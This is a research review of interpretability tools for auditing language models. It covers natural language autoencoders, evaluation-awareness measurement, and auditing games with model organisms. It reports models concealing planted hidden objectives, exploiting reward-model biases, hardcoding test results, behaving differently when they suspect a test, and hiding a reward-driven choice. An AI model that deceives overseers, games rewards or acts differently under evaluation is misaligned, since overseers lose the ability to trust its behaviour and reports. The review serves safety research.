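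Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. A few true fragments may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which is about the last token, matters far more than the rest. An NLA that started from final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern. If a certain kind of text reliably leads to a certain kind of falsehood, the reconstructor can learn the connection. Both explanations may be true. Dingeto's 2% fits the idea that most details don't matter, and the near-misses for Grizzell's name look like a pattern.

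This experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's own configuration for that model. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer makes far more true claims at a lower FVE of about 0.61, so a larger model may be much more truthful. The comparison also shows that FVE is a poor measure of truthfulness. Nobody has repeated the false start on a large model.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

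Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem would remain even if confabulations about the text disappeared. They divide a description into identifying clauses, which pick out the activation, and characterizing clauses, which describe what that activation does in the model.

In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may already be enough to reconstruct the state. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim is true.

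They contrast this with an intervention. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' explanation was that one internal feature stood for Texas. When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation of what the feature did would probably have failed this test.

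In Anthropic's deletion experiment, true claims mattered more than false ones, which might seem to answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld respond that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment tested only identifying clauses. They also think the results fit a simpler account, in which a claim helps more the closer its wording lands to the right activation. In this account, true claims about a text land closest on average, and relevant false claims land closer than unrelated ones.

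This seems right about what the score measures, but it doesn't follow that characterizing clauses are usually false. A verbalizer is a capable language model that has learned a lot about how activations relate to text. It may often describe a state's role correctly, though we can't tell from the score how often it does.

### Cases that other methods confirmed

The better reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from cases where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked a description in some other way.

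In the carrot couplet, Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before it had written anything, the description mentioned a rabbit several times, as if the model had already chosen its rhyme. The team edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference $\Delta$ between the two:

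$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

The vector might simply promote the word "mouse", but this objection doesn't apply to the team's other steering experiment. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. No number appeared in the edit, so the vector must have changed something the choice depends on. However, the original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt,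 and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept both results but don't think they show that the score is a good test of explanations. The edited words changed the reconstruction, but the experimenters learned what the state does by steering the model and watching its output. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the vector may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalized, so it is unclear whether the original state was a belief about rewards.

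Another weakness of this intervention is its size. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as the activation. The patching experiments showed that a change that large can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. When the team replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding to it, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement did work on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

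Two other cases involve no steering. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. Across five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The team suspected faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and found such data when they searched for it.

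The other case was an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, for which the team had rigged the model's calculator tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then went back to its own result. To check this, the team used an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active from the original problem onwards and outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

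These two cases are the best evidence for the method. In both, a different kind of evidence supported the hypothesis. In the language case, the prompts contained little or nothing that pointed to a particular language, so the verbalizer can't have identified the language by recovering nearby text.

In the calculator case, the descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer. Because these references did not appear any earlier, the team took them to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test this interpretation.

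The cases show that verbalizers can suggest true and surprising hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them. A handful of chosen examples can't show how often the hypotheses are true. Šekrst and Geld's strongest point is that researchers can check some descriptions by looking for faulty training data or tracing a calculation, but may have nothing to check a description against when it concerns a hidden objective or strategic deception in a deployed model.

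They propose listing claims that identify something separately from claims that characterize it, and treating the characterizing claims as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. Editing a clause is an easy first test. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

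### Telling a true account from a similar false one

Denamganaï directly measured how much a description helps a reader tell what is true. He used about 95 real conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account with one or two claims changed, for instance from "reality-shifting" to "time-traveling". A judge model read the verbalizer's description and had to pick the true account.

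Such a test can give away its own answer, because the rivals are all edits of the true account. Denamganaï therefore repeated it with a description from a different conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right description closes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

For Qwen, the AUC was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the same judge read the conversation itself, the gain was 92 to 100%. Yet the descriptions were good at identifying conversations, and the judge's AUC on Qwen's descriptions was 0.857 when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. This is close to what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since a description can single out the right conversation and still be little help in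 telling what is true of it.

The test is somewhat harsh on verbalizers because each description came from a single token near the end of a conversation, and one activation needn't contain every earlier detail. A linear probe on the same activation gained only 17%, and that gain nearly vanished when Denamganaï reworded the true account, so much of the missing detail may never have been in the activation. The score for reading the conversation is also slightly inflated, because he kept only rival accounts that another judge could reject by reading it.

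Claims about the text also matter less, because an auditor can check them by reading the text. Denamganaï's second experiment tested a claim about the model's own processing. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, after a hint such as a professor's opinion. The hint changed some answers, and in other cases it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, but running the question without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

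A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had made the difference, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them gained no more than 8%. This is more worrying than the first result because the verbalizer omitted information that was present in the activation.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 steps of training, neither more training nor a better recipe made the verbalizer's descriptions more informative about whether a hint had caused an error. They suspect that activations hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests that activations do sometimes hold this information, though he used different models and a different kind of hint.

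### Changing the training

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B essays by writers with nine native languages and asked it to guess each writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. The same was true when it guessed an author's age group or the period in which a book was written. The verbalizer had therefore revealed information that the model represents but doesn't report well. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer these things from the text, so an auditor with a strong model may not learn anything new from a weak model's verbalizer.

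As further training improved the reconstruction, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind an unwritten calculation. Bazzani and Mossing think this information is replaced by details that help the reconstruction more. In a related experiment, they gave the verbalizer the activations of twelve consecutive tokens, and it began to quote the text at length. A reconstructor given only the text of those twelve tokens, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64. The full system reached about 0.8, so much of a good score can come from repeating the input.

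Lek and colleagues tried to fix the objective itself. They point out that if activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that receive that description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, so the error is still 2, the same as with no description. The score gives no credit for a true and useful statement.

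The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now helps because it rules out directions that the noisy copy alone does not. The table shows the share of claims that the text did not support.

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
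| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative as before. That is an improvement, but most claims still had no support in the text, and the new objective, like the old one, doesn't reward truth.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly, using a judge model to check each description's claims against the text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. For example, it described a notice about an award ceremony for students of Korean as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward only for fifty steps at the end of normal training worked better, making the checkable claims substantially more accurate and the descriptions only a little vaguer. But the judge's instructions give no credit or penalty for claims it can't check,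 such as those about the model's inner state.

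## Measuring whether Claude believes it is being tested

Claims about whether a model believes it is being tested affect how we interpret nearly every safety test. In one simulated scenario, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it, and also that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic uses the scenario to test whether Claude will blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't, and it never mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. But the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Opus 4.6 held back because it believed Kyle was fictional, we learn little about how it would treat a real engineer.

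There is no ground truth for whether Claude believes it is being tested, and its written remarks are a poor guide. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 recognized evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who tracked only those remarks would have thought that awareness was falling.

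Asking a model whether it believes it is being tested alerts it to the test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The model may also lie, or work out the answer in hindsight from cues it hadn't put together at the time. Knowing where a prompt came from doesn't show what the model believes either, because real users send jailbreaks that look like tests, and a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

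### Fifty tokens and a grader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried to use Opus 4.6's activations to tell whether it believed it was being tested. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. Another model, the grader, judged whether each description referred to a test. If at least one of the 50 did, they counted Opus 4.6 as aware in that transcript.

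It was hard to distinguish descriptions of a test from descriptions of a subject or format. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions), but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader. So the grader classifies descriptions much as a person would, but the descriptions may still be false, since this verbalizer often gets details wrong.

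Flagging a transcript on the strength of one token magnifies small error rates. If each description of an ordinary transcript has a probability $p$ of setting off the grader wrongly, and the errors are independent, the share of ordinary transcripts flagged is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per token flags about 5% of transcripts, and a rate of 1% flags about 39%. In practice, errors probably cluster in a few transcripts, which would lower both figures. But a hand check of 186 descriptions can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, so the team needed real transcripts as a control.

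The team used 50 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but a result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The rule can also miss awareness. If signs of it appear at 1% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 will miss them all about 61% of the time. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the written remarks were a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But the verbalizer also didn't mention a test when describing tokens right next to such a remark, which is the closest thing here to a known correct answer.

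### Three ways to move the belief

We can't directly observe how confident Opus 4.6 is that it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for things that ought to raise or lower that confidence and checked whether their measure moved the same way. This is like checking that an unmarked thermometer rises near a fire and falls in snow, which tests the direction of a change but not its size.

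They first compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real use. The controls were the coding transcripts, ordinary user conversations and, as a harder case, conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. Measured awareness was low on the controls but exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Because the noise floor is uncertain, a result only slightly above 5% is weak evidence, but the overall difference is in the expected direction.

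Next they steered the model by adding a vector to the residual stream at every layer. The vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward testing raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it, even on GPQA and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where the model's writing showed no awareness. In transcripts from an earlier audit covering nine alignment evaluations, six of the evaluations showed almost no awareness before steering. On the other three, both measured and written awareness fell as they steered more strongly away from testing.

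Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One GPQA question listed the readings from a chemical analysis and four lettered options. In the new version, a user says "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized" and asks which of four isomers fits. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

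Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness but that its numbers are useful only for comparisons. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time. They also call the choice of any one token in 50 arbitrary.

### Belief or benchmark format

Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show some internal state tracking the difference between evaluations and deployment, but they object that nothing shows this state is a belief about being tested. A state that responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

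The GPQA example shows how easily this could happen. The rewritten question was less likely to be a test, but it also lacked the lettered options and exam wording, so a detector that responds only to format would have stopped responding too. The grader also counts "a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, although that phrase is nearly a description of a format.

The steering result is harder to explain by formatting alone, because the vector came from a statement about testing, not from a benchmark's layout. But the team added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may just have described the added vector. That would show that the verbalizer can recognize the concept of testing, but not that the model normally believes it is being tested.

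Suppose a developer reformats a test, sees measured test awareness drop to zero, and concludes that the model now believes the test is real use. If the measure was tracking the test's format, the model's belief might not have changed.

Researchers can separate the two readings by varying format and context independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. She trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts. She trained another on those two groups plus casual lines from a dialogue benchmark and real user prompts that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of each of the four groups that the probes classified as evaluations.

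| Probe | Benchmark questions | Casual lines from a benchmark | Ordinary user prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize benchmark layout. It classified almost none of the user prompts as evaluations when they were rewritten in academic language without that layout, so tone made no difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites this result and uses rewritten prompts to control for the same kind of artifact.

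The second probe's apparent success may have nothing to do with evaluation, because each group came from a different source. The probe could have learned to recognize the dialogue benchmark's short opening lines and the rewriting model's style instead. Neither probe classified any prompt from two sets of harmful requests as an evaluation, although researchers use these sets to test safety.

More fundamentally, the 94.5% may not be an error. If someone rewrites a user's question as a multiple-choice item with four options, a model may well believe it is being tested. The model would be wrong about where the prompt came from, but a probe that detected this belief would be correct. Devbunova's labels record the source of each prompt, while the dispute is about whether the model believes it is being tested.

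A cleaner experiment would keep the format fixed and change only what the model has reason to believe. Researchers could teach a model that a certain company runs evaluations, then put the company's name into otherwise identical prompts. The prompts shouldn't state outright that they are tests, because a verbalizer could pick up the word from the text. Donnelly and colleagues describe a model that Hua and colleagues trained to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Hua and colleagues used it to study steering, but it could also be used to check a verbalizer.

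### A model that marks its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to show on each prompt whether it recognized a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning while still printing § in its answers.

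When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, it printed the symbol on 99.7% of MMLU questions and on 14.8% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. Adding a statement that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate on the same MMLU questions to 0.1%, so the symbol can't depend on format alone.

But the label covers only some kinds of suspicion. The model reacted to questions that looked like exam questions, as the original Qwen did in its written reasoning, and not to cues that someone was testing its intentions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it printed the symbol 5% of the time. On a set of simulated workplace dilemmas, which are the same kind of test as the blackmail test, it did so 0.2% of the time, and only 0.4% when told that it was being evaluated.

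The team then tested whether interpretability methods could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. They built the methods on the original Qwen so that the methods would not depend on the symbol's meaning. One method, the Jacobian lens, approximates a network's later layers with an average linear map to see which words an activation makes more likely. The table shows AUROCs just before the model starts reasoning, for the version of each method with the best median.

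| Test set | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because the team chose the best of ten probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts after seeing the results. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a method could score well there without detecting any awareness. Probes built by contrasting statements about testing with statements about deployment, including one from an Anthropic system card, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, which is about chance.

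The experiment didn't test natural language autoencoders, so it isn't direct evidence against Anthropic's measure. The symbol is also a trained habit, so a method that tracked a broader kind of suspicion would score worse when it disagreed with the symbol. Still, the test was meant to be easy, with conspicuous cues and a known answer for every prompt.

### Measures that pass the same checks and disagree

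Anthropic has continued to report measurements of unspoken awareness of being tested in its system cards for new models. For Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic applied the verbalizer only at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming reply. It found awareness in 7.6% of turns in simulated audits, mostly unspoken, and couldn't classify another 9.4%. In 465 Claude Code transcripts, it found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%.

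In one audit case, a simulated bank customer asked about adding a beneficiary and hinted at suicidal intent. The model gently offered crisis resources, and its reasoning treated the customer as a person in possible distress, but the verbalizer described a safety test. A separate probe for evaluation awareness also responded strongly to this transcript, though the two methods agreed only weakly across all transcripts.

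For Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic dropped the rule that one token is enough. It sampled 300 tokens per transcript and reported the share whose descriptions showed awareness of being tested, a measure much less sensitive to a single error. It compared this share with a score from three probes and with the model's answer when asked how likely the transcript was to be synthetic.

All three measures distinguished audits from real coding sessions and were higher for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with each other. On audits built from real Claude Code sessions, the probes scored about the same as on real sessions, while the verbalizer and the follow-up question indicated markedly more awareness. Anthropic suggests that there may be several kinds of evaluation awareness, or that some of the measures are noisy or biased.

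This is good evidence for Šekrst and Geld's objection. Three measures can all move in the right direction but disagree about which transcripts the model took for tests, so that movement can't establish that any one of them measures the belief. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in open models. Probe scores and written remarks agreed on average, but a high probe score on a given prompt didn't mean that the model would mention a test.

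### Behaviour when researchers suppress awareness

Safety teams care whether a model believes it is being tested mainly because the belief may change its behaviour. They can check this by steering the model's activations against the belief. In an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing three vectors related to awareness of testing reduced the model's written remarks about testing and moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

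The results for Mythos 5, with steering a tenth as strong, were less clear. Only one vector, from prompts about agents that act differently when observed, clearly both lowered written awareness and raised misbehaviour. A vector from the simplest contrast, between being tested and having a conversation, had no more effect than control vectors from sentences about trains. Anthropic also warns that this vector may make a model more conversational and friendly, as Aranguri and Bloom had found. The vectors in the Opus 4.6 steering test closely resemble it, so they may also have changed more than the model's confidence that it was being tested.

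Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. More realistic tests may not remove the distinction, because some audit scenarios are inherently suspicious, such as a user asking a purchasing assistant to obtain weapons-grade nuclear material. If such a request would make the model equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide to its behaviour there. Anthropic can't check this because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

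## Auditing models whose hidden objective is known in advance

To tell which of Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness is right, researchers would need to know what Claude believes. They can avoid this problem by choosing the answer themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a trait into a model, and a second group investigates the model without knowing the trait. The first group compares the second group's report with the trait it planted. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

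The game tests a whole investigation, in which auditors need accurate explanations but also have to look in the right place and recognize what matters. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) see such games as a way to find out whether audits miss things, which an audit of an ordinary model can't show.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

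*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers gave their model the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when the high score is a mistake.

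Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training. The first stage trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

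The result is a model with dozens of odd habits, all for the same reason. An auditor who notices that the model puts chocolate in every recipe has found only one of these habits. To win, the auditor must discover that the model has learned that its habits exploit errors in reward models.

Four human teams audited the model, and three found the hidden objective. Some of their evidence came from SAE features, but Anthropic says that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the behaviour to the training data that caused it. Even if the four teams had been identical, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The same people also cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had only one team of auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, so they could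 not estimate a detection rate.

### Automated auditors with and without the training data

A language model can play the same game hundreds of times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. The agent that Bricken and colleagues built could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the team pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the win rate rose to 42%. The team had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

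Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford paper. The researchers worry that the first SAE was mostly just a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. With a real hidden objective, there might be no such documents to find, for instance if the model inferred the objective from many harmless-looking examples.

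The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. Without access to the target's training data, agents won 12 to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then had the verbalizer describe activations across the reply. Some of the descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

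When agents could search all the training data, the NLA still raised their win rate and the SAE still didn't. When they could search only the first-stage data, which included the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. These agents won more often than the ones with all the data, because the agents with all the data expected misalignment to come from later training and searched there.

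The win without training data is the most interesting result, but it has a confound. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford paper, and it sometimes named the paper even when the prompt was as general as a question about hidden goals. As with activation oracles, its answers may have come from its weights instead of the activation. The win therefore doesn't show that the activation contained the motive, let alone that the motive led the target to put chocolate in the recipe. An auditor looking for secrets may not mind, since the verbalizer got that information from the target. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether its answers depend on the target's activations.

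The team also relied on earlier research to choose the layer. They read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where that research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model, their explanations often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an ordinary model would not have known which layer to choose.

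The team also changed the scoring rubric. They thought it gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause for such evidence, and they adjusted the rubric until the automated grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. This seems reasonable, but the clause could only help tools that read internals. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

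### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Tests on one model with one objective can't show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

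The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method showed the model only good answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, KTO, also penalized answers that revealed it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

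| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A batch of text openings for the target to continue, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| A batch of chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A batch of replies whose first words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

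The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, and each uses a helper model to write the whole batch of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

Interpretability tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting their hidden objective. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with one of five such tools. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

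A tool that only gives the auditing agent more information can still lower its success, because the agent spends some of its limited effort on the tool. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases, the evidence was good but the agent couldn't use it. For example, one model cheated on coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. An SAE feature pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

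The tools did sometimes help the agent find the hidden behavior. One document-trained model gave skeptical answers about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. The SAE raised that to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, though two of the batch tools each raised it to 15.

These success rates are generous in that a run counted as a success if any one of the agent's ten guesses was right. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

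### Traces that narrow training leaves behind

The tool that has the target model continue raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. Those models learned their behaviour from raw text, so the tool may succeed by recovering something like the training documents. If so, the high score comes partly from how the researchers planted the trait.

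Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this worry on 33 models that other researchers had used or could have used as model organisms. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of random web text and computed the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h^{\text{trained}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\right)$$

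Although the passages had nothing to do with the planted trait, these differences revealed the topic of the training data when the team converted them into words or added them to the model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". With the differences added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a physicist with something like a baking manual.

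They gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5 and graded its account of each model's training on a scale of 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the agent identified the broad topic, and a 4 or 5 required specifics.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with both models, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
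| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

The team thinks this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. When they replaced the activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's, predictions got worse on the training data, as overfitting would imply, and improved on general text in two of three models. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left faint traces or none.

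This is strong evidence that planted traits can be unusually easy to find. It applies most directly to methods that compare a model with its original. It also supports the suspicion that planted secrets are unusually easy to find with activation oracles.

### The same habit planted in different ways

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, their agents no longer averaged above 2. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this remedy much less reliable in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in models with about a billion parameters, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that the habit appeared about equally often. In eight comparisons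 using an activation oracle, mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made no real difference in four.

Success varied widely across the seven methods even though the models behaved alike, and the methods ranked differently for different habits. Two more realistic ways of planting a habit usually made it harder to find. In one, the team worked the habit into the original developers' data for a late stage of training. In the other, called distillation, they trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the habit. An oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The rate was only 5.6% for models distilled from one that had learned the habit from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called DPO.

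Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on a model, and that a student model doesn't inherit this mark. The models are very small and their habits trivial, so the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model. But the results make it hard to treat success on one planted trait as a measure of how good a tool is.

Artificial training can also make a trait harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that this training often damages the model, for instance by making it repeat itself in ordinary conversation. Among 19 of the Lottery models, those that kept more of their general knowledge had habits that were easier to read (correlation 0.76) with the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into the words it makes more likely.

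They then planted biases in Llama-3.1-8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit the 163 versions that had learned their bias well enough. Activation differences revealed almost nothing about these biases in models trained without unrelated chat data, so narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace. Perhaps this is because the training data also included otherwise similar patients, and the model learned to answer normally for them.

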